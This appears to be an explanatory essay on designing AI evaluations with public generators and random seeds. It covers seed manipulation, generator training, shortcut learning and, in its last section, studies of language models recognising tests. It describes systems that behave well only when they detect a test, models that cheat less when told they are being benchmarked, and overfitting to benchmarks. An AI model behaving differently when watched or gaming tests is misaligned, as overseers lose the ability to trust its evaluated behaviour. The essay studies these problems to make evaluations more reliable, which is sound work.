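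SMT-COMP's *Participants* lists the numbers for the 2007 competition, which didn't use a stock index to calculate the seed. The team behind the solver Z3 supplied 1, the Fx7 team 42 and the Spear team 1,548,658,345. The seven integers that counted added up to 1,674,572,519, so the seed was 600,830,695. Two more solvers came from organisers, and their numbers didn't count.

If the Z3 team had submitted last and had seen the other six numbers, it could have made the seed exactly 42 by submitting 472,911,172 instead of 1. It could also have produced any other seed it had found by grinding. Whoever contributes last, knowing the other numbers, controls the sum completely, however random those numbers are. This could happen under the 2026 rules, because teams submit through public requests on GitHub, where a late entrant can read the earlier ones.

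The stock index takes away most of this control because nobody knows its opening value until the exchange opens. It adds only a little randomness. If the index is near 20,000 and traders can predict its opening value to within a range of 100 points, there are about 10,000 possible values, or 13 bits. The last team can still choose a range of 10,000 neighbouring seeds, but it can't choose which seed in that range is drawn, and the lucky and unlucky ones nearly cancel out. In the example with 200 markets, choosing the best range would gain a system only about 0.15 points, provided that neighbouring seeds give unrelated selections.

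The timing has to be exact, but the 2026 rules are slightly vague about it. They refer to a date in the timeline, but the timeline has no separate entry for the index. If they mean the deadline itself, 10 June, the exchange would open almost a day before the deadline had passed everywhere on Earth, and the last team to submit could again control the seed. The organisers probably mean 11 June, because another clause allows the competition to start once the exchange has opened on the day after the deadline. Ambiguity could also help a dishonest organiser, since a free choice between three opening values would be worth about 3 points in the market example.

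A solver can't change after the deadline and may not communicate with other machines, so the seed doesn't have to be secret once the organisers have calculated it. They use it to seed C's ordinary random() function, which is good enough for this purpose.

In 2013 the organisers of the SMT competition replaced it with a study of how its design affected the results. *The 2014 SMT Competition*, by Cok, Déharbe and Weber, reports that different random selections of problems gave different winning orders in a large fraction of samples. The 2014 rules already included a seed made from the teams' numbers and the stock index, but the organisers found enough computing time to run all 67,426 eligible problems and didn't need to select any. Running them all has become harder since then. The 2025 competition took almost ten years of processor time, and Winterer and colleagues reduced the number of problems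 for 2026. A fair draw prevents manipulation, but another fair draw might still produce a different winner, so the evaluator also needs more instances when two systems are close.

### Coin flips, beacons and dice

Cryptographers have studied the advantage of the last contributor since Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981). Blum imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car, but neither trusts the other to toss it. In a simple modern solution, one of them commits to a secret bit, for instance by sending a hash of the bit combined with random padding. The other then announces a bit, and the first reveals the secret one. If the bits match, the result is heads.

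An evaluator and a developer can draw a seed in the same way, using 128-bit numbers. The evaluator commits to a random number r. After the freeze, the developer announces a number d, and the seed is r + d modulo 2^128. The evaluator can't steer the seed because it fixed r before seeing d, and the developer can't predict the seed without knowing r. If the evaluator waits until the end of the test to reveal r, the seed also stays secret while the system is answering.

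The evaluator still learns the result first, so if it dislikes the seed, it can blame a technical fault and ask for another round. In the example with 200 markets, the chance to redraw once raises the average score by about 1.4 points if the evaluator uses it whenever the first seed gives a below-average score. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no coin-flipping protocol between two parties can remove this kind of bias entirely. But the two sides can agree to publish every abandoned round, so that repeated faults would look suspicious.

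Larger groups can have the same problem. The anonymity network Tor also generates shared random numbers, but its method does not prevent bias, according to Kudelski Security's *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019).

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes unpredictable random numbers at fixed times. NIST, the US standards agency, has a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It signs and time-stamps each value and adds a hash of the previous one, so even NIST can't change an old value unnoticed. These measures don't prove that NIST didn't know a value in advance. *NIST Randomness Beacon*, a 2013 post on a cryptography mailing list, objects that users have to trust NIST. It favors hashing some unpredictable public value instead, but concedes that one with as much randomness as the beacon is hard to find.

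Users can combine several beacons to rely less on any one operator, but the last operator to publish might then adjust its value after seeing the others to influence the combined result. In NIST's draft standard, each value therefore includes a commitment to the next one, so the operator has to fix its next value before seeing what the other beacons publish.

The beacon drand removes the last contributor's advantage differently. Each member of a group holds one share of a private key. In every round, at least a threshold number of members sign a message that contains the round number. Software combines their partial signatures into one, and the hash of that signature is the random value. drand's *Cryptography* explains that the combined signature is the same whichever members contribute, so the last to sign can't influence it. Anyone can check it against the group's public key. Colluding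 members can't predict the signature unless they reach the threshold. If they do, they can calculate future values early but can't change them.

An evaluator using any beacon has to announce in advance which value it will use, and the beacon must publish that value after the freeze. A beacon that publishes once a minute produces 1,440 values a day. An evaluator that could choose among them afterwards would gain more than 11 points in the market example.

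Colorado uses a simpler method to audit its elections, checking the vote counts by examining a random sample of paper ballots by hand. At a public meeting, people roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times, and the digits form the seed for a program that picks the ballots. The counties have to submit their ballot lists and results beforehand, which corresponds to the freeze. Twenty digits allow 10^20 seeds, about as many as 66 bits. Anybody can follow the procedure without knowing cryptography, although people who aren't in the room have to trust the witnesses or a video. Rolling last is no advantage unless the roller can control the die. Even then, the roller can choose from only ten seeds, which is worth about 5 points according to the table above.

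Dice rolls, stock indices and beacon values are all public, and NIST warns users not to use its values as secret keys. If the seed has to stay secret until the end of the test, the evaluator can mix in a secret number:

seed = H(r, b)

Here b is the beacon value, r is a random 128-bit number that the evaluator commits to before b appears, and H is a cryptographic hash function. The developer can't calculate the seed without r, and the evaluator doesn't know b when it chooses r. The evaluator could still abandon the test after seeing b, but outsiders would know from the published commitment that it had planned a test.

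## Training on everything the generator can produce

A developer can raise p, the system's average mark over everything the generator can make, by training the system on the public generator's output, however well the evaluator draws the seeds. This is called generator training. At a millisecond each, 100,000 practice markets take less than two minutes to build. The central objection to applying Kerckhoffs's principle to AI tests is that, after generator training, fresh seeds may only confirm a high score that has little to do with real use.

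### Two errors in one score

Let u be the average mark the system would get under the use distribution, in the markets it will meet after release. The measured score p̂ differs from u by the sum of two errors:

p̂ − u = (p̂ − p) + (p − u)

The error p̂ − p arises because the test contains only some of the instances the generator can make. Part of it is chance, which Hoeffding's bound limits. If the system saw the test instances in training, memorisation also contributes, and fresh seeds remove that part. The error p − u comes from the difference between the generator distribution and the use distribution, so it stays the same however the evaluator draws the seeds.

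The invented figures below show how often three versions of a pricing system price fairly, ignoring chance variation. One version has had no practice, one has trained on 1,000 published markets, and one has trained on 100,000 markets that the developer generated.

| Version | Published markets | Fresh markets | Real markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 62% | 62% | 58% |
| Trained on the published markets | 97% | 65% | 58% |
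| Trained on generated markets | 96% | 96% | 62% |

A comparison of public and private seeds, like the one in PARAMETR-Bench, would detect the version that trained on the published markets, because its score drops by 32 points on fresh ones. The version that trained on generated markets scores 96% on both sets, but prices fairly in only 62% of real markets. Training raised its score by 34 points on generated markets and by only 4 points on real ones.

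The missing 34 points could arise as follows. The generator makes markets with 3 to 12 sellers, and each number is equally likely. Suppose that 60% of real markets have two sellers, 30% have three and 10% have more. If the system prices fairly in 45% of two-seller markets, 85% of three-seller markets and 97.2% of larger ones, then

p = 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.972 ≈ 0.96

u = 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.972 ≈ 0.62

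An evaluator who knows how common each type of market is can correct part of this without changing the generator, by scoring each number of sellers separately and weighting the scores by how often those markets really occur. For markets with at least three sellers, this lowers the result from 96% to 88%. The remaining drop, from 88% to 62%, comes from two-seller markets, which the generator can't make from any seed. The evaluator would have to notice that these markets are missing and extend the generator to include them.

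### From memorising levels to learning the generator

A system can memorise the instances it practises on or learn what they have in common, and the number of instances strongly affects which it does. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) measured this on the 16 generated video games of Procgen. Systems were trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested on new levels. In almost every game, systems trained on small sets did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. It took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

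In another experiment, the systems always played the levels in the same order. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on randomly chosen levels, they found that the systems had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

A 2020 competition on these games showed a similar effect. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports the scores on a scale from 0 to roughly 1. The winning team's method scored 0.77 with unlimited training levels and 0.61 with only 200 levels per game. The organisers' baseline scored 0.37 and 0.20, respectively. These scores are slightly inflated because the organisers counted the best of three trials.

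The organisers also kept four games secret from the entrants. But the entrants' programs trained on each secret game before playing it in the test, so the competition tested how well a method learns a new game, not whether a system that has mastered 16 games can play a seventeenth.

Once a system scores as well on new levels as on practised ones, memorisation no longer inflates its score, but it may still have learned only what the generator's levels have in common. A developer with a public generator can easily produce 10,000 levels. The systems tested were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so a current model might need far fewer.

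### When practising on the generator is fair

In some fields, nobody would object to training on a generator's problems, because they cover the skill being tested and passing the test is much the same as having the skill. Suppose a generator produces multiplication problems by drawing two whole numbers below a trillion. A system that practises on these problems is learning to multiply, and if it gets 99.9% of fresh ones right, it can multiply numbers like these.

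Even here, the generator's distribution can hide a weakness. The chance that both numbers are below 1,000 is about one in 10^18, so a system could fail at 7 × 8 without the test ever showing it.

The simulated market covers a much narrower part of its field. Every market lasts 100 days and has exactly two supply shocks. A system trained on 100,000 of them might learn that costs never rise again after the second shock, and that any later price increase by a rival must be an invitation to collude. Refusing to follow the rival would earn full marks in the test. In a real market with a third shock, the same refusal could make the system sell below cost.

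There is a good case for allowing such practice anyway. Everybody wants the system to price fairly, and simulated markets may be a good way to teach it to do so. A public generator could therefore be useful for training even if the test scores become less informative.

But training on the generator's output also distorts comparisons between developers. In the table above, a developer that trained on generated markets would beat one that didn't by 34 points, although their systems differ by only 4 points in real markets. Readers can't correct for this unless they know which developers trained this way. An evaluator could ask developers to disclose it, but would have to trust their answers.

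The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official ranking tries to discount any gain from preparing specifically for the test, including by training on many generated lookalikes of its tasks or building hand-written strategies into the software around a model. The foundation wants to measure how systems handle problems that nobody prepared them for, so any special preparation defeats the purpose. An evaluator of fair pricing can be less strict about such preparation, provided that most of what the system learns from practice carries over to real markets.

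### The same puzzles, drawn in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, used a set of logic puzzles called SimpleLogic to test whether training can go wrong even when the generator can make every problem in its field. Each puzzle gives some facts about Alice (she is smart and cautious), some rules (if smart and cautious, then sad) and a query (is she sad?). The answer is True if the query follows from the facts and rules, and False if it doesn't. A puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and takes up to six steps of reasoning.

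To draw a random puzzle, somebody first has to decide how likely each one should be. Making them all equally likely works badly, because there are far more ways to build a large puzzle than a small one. More than 99.99% of the draws would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two sampling programs:

- The rules-first program picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out the answer.
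- The answers-first program decides which adjectives are true of Alice, and then draws facts and rules that agree with this.

Both programs can produce every puzzle, but with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues drew 560,000 puzzles from each program, held some back for testing, and trained the language model BERT on the rest from one program or the other. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles BERT got right, by the number of reasoning steps a puzzle requires.

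| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

BERT was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the program it had trained on, but sometimes did little better than chance on puzzles from the other program. An evaluator with only one of the programs could not have discovered this by drawing new seeds, however many they drew.

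BERT was large enough to do the reasoning properly. Zhang and colleagues proved this by setting its parameters by hand to make a version that solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. Training did not teach BERT this reasoning, because the puzzles contain clues that are easier to learn than logic. The more rules a puzzle has, the more likely some chain of them leads to the query. Half of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules have the answer True, compared with 93% of those with 80 rules. A system can therefore do well by counting rules, as long as the relationship between the count and the answer stays the same.

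Removing a clue from the training data helps a little. Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for each number of rules up to 80, so that the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer. A model trained on these puzzles got 68% of the six-step answers-first puzzles right, compared with 57% before. But there are too many clues to remove them all, and combined clues predict the answer better. The answer is True for 91% of the rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, and for 99% of those that also have 58 rules of a certain average length. Balancing the answers for that one combination would have meant generating at least 56 times as many puzzles.

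Training BERT on puzzles from both programs didn't solve the problem either. It did almost perfectly on a mixture of the two, but when Zhang and colleagues changed the answers-first program slightly, so that puzzles had more alternative proofs, BERT's accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55%.

BERT dates from 2018 and answers in a single pass, without writing out any steps. Current reasoning models would probably solve most of these puzzles, whichever program generated them. They could still rely on a similar clue in a harder field, where the clue is much easier to learn than the skill.

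### How much carries over in newer models

More recent work shows that training on a generator's output can also improve abilities the generator doesn't test. Sileo and colleagues built Reasoning Core, a collection of 50 generators for tasks such as equations, planning, logic and code. They used its output as 20% of the training data for a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared that model with one that got ordinary data in place of the 20%. Each figure in the table is an average over five training runs.

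| Outside test | Ordinary data only | With Reasoning Core | With Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and calculating) | 33.1 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 46.8 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| BBH (algorithmic tasks) | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 |

The gain on DROP is large, though some of it may come from practice in giving short answers, which both DROP and the generators require. The gains on LogiQA and ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) are not much bigger than the variation between runs. Reasoning Gym, the older collection by Stojanovski and colleagues, raised the score on DROP but lowered it on BBH. Two other collections slightly lowered the score on DROP. So practice on generators can improve scores on other tests, but an evaluator can't assume that it will.

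Mastering a generator's tasks is weak evidence that the training helps on other tasks. Sileo and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on 95 Reasoning Gym tasks, one at a time. It scored at least 0.90 on 6 tasks and 0.05 or less on 45. Training on tasks it partly learned helped most on other tasks, and training on tasks it mastered was no more useful. The researchers suggest that a system may reach the top score by mastering a narrow range of outputs.

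Training on a wider range of tasks seems to help. Training on only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had looked most useful in development produced lower scores on most outside tests than training on the full collection. The researchers' own planning generator varies the rules of each imaginary world as well as its starting position, so a system can't succeed just by knowing one world well. All this evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

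The ARC-AGI tests provide evidence on larger models. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People wrote each task by hand, with its own rule, and the official scores come from tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private. The foundation doesn't offer a generator, but anybody can study the public tasks and write one.

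*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how many entrants trained on generated tasks. The program re-arc makes unlimited new instances of the rules in the original training tasks. In the BARC project, a language model wrote new generators. The team NVARC made synthetic puzzles on a larger scale, trained a small model on 3.26 million samples, and won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private tasks.

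Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, conclude that keeping the tasks secret no longer prevents overfitting. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, a model trained on enough material of that type can do well without the general ability the test should measure. They believe this has happened with both grid versions of ARC-AGI, but can't tell whether developers did it deliberately. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an easy way to overfit like this. A model invents new tasks in the same format, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks.

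Chollet and colleagues cite a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention the test. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material. It doesn't show how many points the model gained from this training, and the researchers say they can't measure that.

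The experiments by Nguyen and Trinh suggest that synthetic practice is less powerful than it sounds. They wrote 12,000 rules as small programs, keeping a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of inputs, and made 95,993 tasks from them. They then continued the training of NVARC's model and tested it on 120 hidden tasks:

| Further training | Score on hidden tasks |
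|---|---|
| None | 28.96 |
| 1,920 records of real tasks | 31.72 |
| The same records and all the synthetic tasks | 28.61 |

Scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the synthetic tasks may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. None of the other models trained with synthetic tasks beat the one trained only on real tasks.

One possible reason is that the synthetic tasks, despite using 12,000 different rules, don't look much like the real ones. The output grid has the same shape as the input grid in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% of the pairs in the public evaluation tasks. The synthetic inputs are also about twice as large and always contain six colours. Another possibility is that the model had already learned what it could from NVARC's synthetic puzzles.

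Systems have since solved most of the private grid tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the results released on 4 December 2026, and that the best reached 91.25%. He credits symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt to each task during the test. The scores can't show how much practice on similar puzzles contributed.

The foundation responded to training on lookalike tasks by making the next version, ARC-AGI-3, harder to prepare for. It consists of small games without instructions, and its 110 private games are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. The foundation considers two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

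The foundation also tested how far preparation for particular games carries over to others. Researchers had written software to help models play three of the public games, and the foundation tried it on the rest. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% using standard software that lets a model keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Practice on 25 public games could hardly explain such a rise on games designed to differ from them. Training on a large number of generated games might have contributed, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

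### A competition that allows tuning

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, combines random instances with open preparation. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer even if every pixel changes slightly. An instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances.

In 2021 the VNN-COMP organisers encouraged everyone who proposed a benchmark to supply a script that generates new random instances, and in 2022 they required it. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, explain that the scripts were meant to stop teams from tuning their programs too closely to particular instances. Teams could still tune for each benchmark, using an initial set of instances, and in practice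 they also tuned for each network. This resembles training an AI model on a generator's output, except that the teams adjusted their programs' settings instead of training a model.

The random instances didn't prevent this broader tuning. According to Brix and colleagues, some programs were so "heavily optimized" for one year's benchmarks that running them on another year's wouldn't give a meaningful measure of progress. Organisers therefore can't measure the field's progress simply by comparing old and new programs on the same benchmarks.

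The scores are still useful to some people. Tuning a program doesn't invalidate its correct proofs, and an engineer with one important network can tune the program for that network too. The scores are more likely to mislead an engineer who has a new network and doesn't know the program in detail. The best programs have many settings that interact in complicated ways, and choosing them poorly can make the programs much less effective.

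Brix and colleagues suggest generating random networks as well as random properties, and restricting tuning. Teams would then have to write programs that choose their own settings. The test would also better match the situation of the engineer with a new network, which would narrow the gap between p and u for that user.

The competition still uses random instances and still lets teams prepare. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams chose their settings before the final test sets became public. The team behind a program called NNV adapted its approach to each benchmark and came fifth of seven. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, came second. Two programs are too few to prove much, but a general program can evidently compete with specialised ones. For 2026, VNN-COMP still asked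 anyone proposing a benchmark to include a way to generate instances from a seed.

### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator who follows Shannon should assume that developers will train on a public generator. It can find out what this does to the score by trying it first:

1. Test an open model on fresh instances from the generator and on a second set that somebody has built in a different way.
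2. Train the model on the generator's output until its score stops rising.
3. Test it again on both sets and compare the gains.

In the example with the three pricing systems, the gain was 34 points on the generator and 4 points in real markets, so about 12% of the gain carried over. An evaluator who found such a figure before publishing the generator would know that a high score is weak evidence of real-world performance once developers have practised on it.

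It's better to compare the gains than the final scores, because the second set may be harder. *PotARCin* (2026), for example, tests models on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, which some developers have reportedly used in training, and on 50 new handmade puzzles in the same format. The new puzzles are probably harder than ARC-AGI-1, by the paper's own rough estimate, so a lower score on them would be as hard to interpret as the gaps in MCP-Atlas.

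A set of 50 puzzles is also small. Suppose training turns 10 wrong answers into right ones and 5 right answers into wrong ones, a gain of 10 points. The 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance. *PotARCin* runs each model twice and calculates its margins as if there were 100 separate puzzles. But if a model's two results on the same puzzle have a correlation of 0.8, the 100 results give only as much information as about 56 independent ones.

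A second generator would provide as many instances as the evaluator wants, but the same people may build the same assumptions into both programs, such as a minimum of three sellers. The SimpleLogic experiment also shows that a system that does well on two sampling programs can fail on a third. Once the second generator is public, developers can train on it too, which is one reason to withhold some families.

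The result also depends on which model is trained. Training a large model for this check takes a lot of compute, but a small one may not learn the same things. Sileo and colleagues trained models on one generator at a time and ranked the generators by how much they helped on outside tasks. For Reasoning Core, two small models from the same family agreed on 84% of the pairwise comparisons between generators, while models from different families agreed on 67% to 69%. For another collection, SynLogic, models from different families agreed on only about 35%, less than the 50% expected by chance. A trial on a small model is therefore most informative about other models in the same family.

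The evaluator can also remove the information that a system needs to answer and check whether its score stays high. The best-known failure of this kind involves RAVEN, a set of generated picture puzzles modelled on an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a grid of figures with one missing and offers eight possible answers. The generator made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one feature of the right one. If the right answer was a large grey square, the wrong ones might include a small grey square, a large black square and a large grey circle. "Large", "grey" and "square" would then be the most common values among the eight answers, so a system could pick the right one without seeing the grid. Neural networks that saw only the eight answers learned to do this.

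In the simulated market, the evaluator could hide all the sellers' costs. A system can't work out the competitive price without them, so its score should fall sharply. If it doesn't, the costs may vary so little that one fixed price is nearly always close enough. The evaluator should train a model on these incomplete markets before testing it, because a model that hasn't seen them may not have learned that price. A developer could find it by training on unlimited data from the public generator.

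A simpler version of the check, which removes the whole question, catches faulty scoring. Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a scorer that gives full marks for any non-empty answer. The check would expose that scorer because the score would stay at 100% without the question.

Evaluators can also screen instances one by one. Nguyen and Trinh ran 12 crude solvers on every synthetic task, such as ones that return the input unchanged or copy an earlier output, and rejected any task that one of them solved. This catches only the shortcuts someone has thought of. Hiding part of each instance from a model can reveal unexpected shortcuts, but only if the clue stays visible. In SimpleLogic, blanking out the words of each rule would leave the number of rules visible, and a trained model would still beat a coin toss on the rules-first puzzles.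 Deleting the rules would also remove that clue, so the test would miss the shortcut.

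## Telling test scenarios from real use

A public generator also shows what its test scenarios look like. Even if the seeds stay secret, a system can learn to recognise these scenarios, or its developer can design it to, and it can then behave well only in them. This differs from generator training, where the system may do its best everywhere but its skill doesn't carry over to real use. A pricing system that recognises the test prices fairly in it but not in real markets, although it could.

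### A limit on how far behaviour can differ

Suppose a detector looks at a market and calls it either a test or real. Its gap is the share of test markets it calls tests minus the share of real markets it calls tests. Distinguishability, D, is the largest gap any detector can achieve. D is 0 if the generator distribution and the use distribution are identical, and 1 if some detector never makes a mistake.

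D limits the difference between p and u, the system's average marks on the generator's markets and in real use:

|p − u| ≤ D

The proof uses the system itself as a detector. The detector labels a market a test whenever the system prices fairly in it, so it labels a share p of the test markets and a share u of the real ones as tests. The gap p − u can't exceed D, the largest gap possible. If the system behaves better in real markets, the opposite rule gives the same limit. For marks between 0 and 1, the detector can label each market a test with a probability equal to its mark.

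The bound holds whatever causes the difference, including generator training. In the earlier example, 90% of generated markets had four or more sellers, compared with 10% of real ones. Counting sellers gives a gap of 80 points, while the system's marks differed by 34 points. A large D doesn't prove that behaviour will differ, because a system may recognise a test and still act as it always does.

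A small D is less reassuring when the behaviour is rare. If D is 1 percentage point, a system could collude in none of the test markets and 1% of real ones, which might be thousands of markets.

### Round costs and familiar names

Suppose the 200 possible costs in the market generator run from $0.50 to $100 in steps of 50 cents. Real costs are usually figures like $17.38, and only 4% of real markets have costs that are all round, meaning multiples of 50 cents. A system that prices fairly when all the costs are round, and colludes otherwise, scores 100% on the test and 4% in real use. This 96-point difference is exactly the gap between how often a detector that checks for round costs flags test markets and how often it flags real ones. New seeds don't help, because the generator produces round costs with every seed.

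The evaluator can fix this by drawing costs to the cent. But anyone who reads the code may also notice that it takes the sellers' names from a list of 300. The evaluator then draws the names from a business register and keeps removing clues until the best detector it can find labels 60% of test markets and 45% of real markets as tests. If no better detector exists, D is 60 − 45 = 15 points, and a system that prices fairly in 95% of test markets also prices fairly in at least 80% of real ones.

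That calculation assumes the system sees one market at a time. A developer that runs the system on its own servers might see all 1,000 test markets arrive together. If a harmless-looking detail appears in 50% of test markets and 45% of real ones, it is nearly useless for telling whether a single market is a test. Over 1,000 markets, the expected counts are 500 and 450. A cutoff of 475 would correctly flag about 94% of test batches and wrongly flag about 6% of real ones, a gap of about 89 points.

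Cryptographers judge ciphers by the same kind of gap, and they commonly require it to be negligible for any feasible program trying to tell ciphertext from random bits. This is easier to achieve than a realistic test, because random bits have an exact mathematical description and a secret key can make a message look like them. Nobody has an exact description of real markets, and keeping the seed secret doesn't make a generated market look real.

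### The Volkswagen case

Regulators measured car emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The Volkswagen cars in Gal's example had software that detected the test and switched them to a cleaner mode, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars really did have low emissions in the laboratory, but not outside it.

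A secret, randomly drawn schedule of speeds would have removed one clue that a car was being tested but left others, such as a steering wheel that stays still while the wheels turn. The EPA responded by adding checks for software that detects such clues and no longer relying only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

### How well language models recognise tests

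Needham and colleagues set the baseline in 2025, when they showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

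Li and colleagues updated the experiment with 413 test transcripts, 333 real ones and 12 models. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. An AUROC of 0.89 implies a gap of at least 53 points at some cutoff, so D is at least that large for this mix of transcripts.

Some of this may come from the models recognising which model wrote a transcript, rather than recognising a test. Differences in which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores. All the models rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues partly correct for this and recommend comparing transcripts from the same family of models.

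In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a much larger gap with OpenAI's own data. They had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read each of GPT-5.2's conversations in full and classify it. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of the conversation | Called a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% |
| SWE-Bench (public, programming) | 100.00% |
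| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private, questions) | 98.89% |
| MonorepoBench (private, programming) | 99.51% |

For each of these tests, the gap is at least 93 points, so the bound allows almost any difference in behaviour. The model mostly relied on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out what the model could do.

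A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A weighted sum of these numbers could separate test prompts from real ones. For each model, more than 93.9% of 3,000 samples contained nothing to suggest that it suspected a test. An evaluator who only searches the model's written reasoning will therefore miss most of this recognition.

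### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour were modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company used such internal evidence to score transcripts of simulated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

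A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

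Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real cases. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the Volkswagen case. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and a false description shifted its performance in the opposite direction from a true one. Information about the scoring may therefore affect a model's behavior more than signs that it is being tested. This is a particular concern for a public generator, because its code includes the scoring rule.

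None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a generator. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model, one with the generator's code and sample output in its training data and one without, and comparing how well each recognises new instances. Williams and colleagues come closest with their comparison of public and private tests, which shows that a test can be easy to recognise even if nobody has published it. But the private tests were already so recognisable that publication could hardly have made them more so, and their content differed from that of the public tests.

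Publishing details of a test may help models recognise it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised which published benchmark it was taking. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026), Cam proposes removing details of specific tests from training data, but acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and needs experiments.

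### Building tests from real records

The most direct way to reduce D is to start from real cases. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this among the company's methods.

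In the pricing example, the evaluator could use the recorded costs and prices of a real market up to some day and let the system set the next price. After that the record is less useful, because the real rivals never responded to the system's price. Agents that use tools have a similar problem, since their actions change files and other things outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, then tested whether a detector could tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first the detector mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the second model got the original conversation, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

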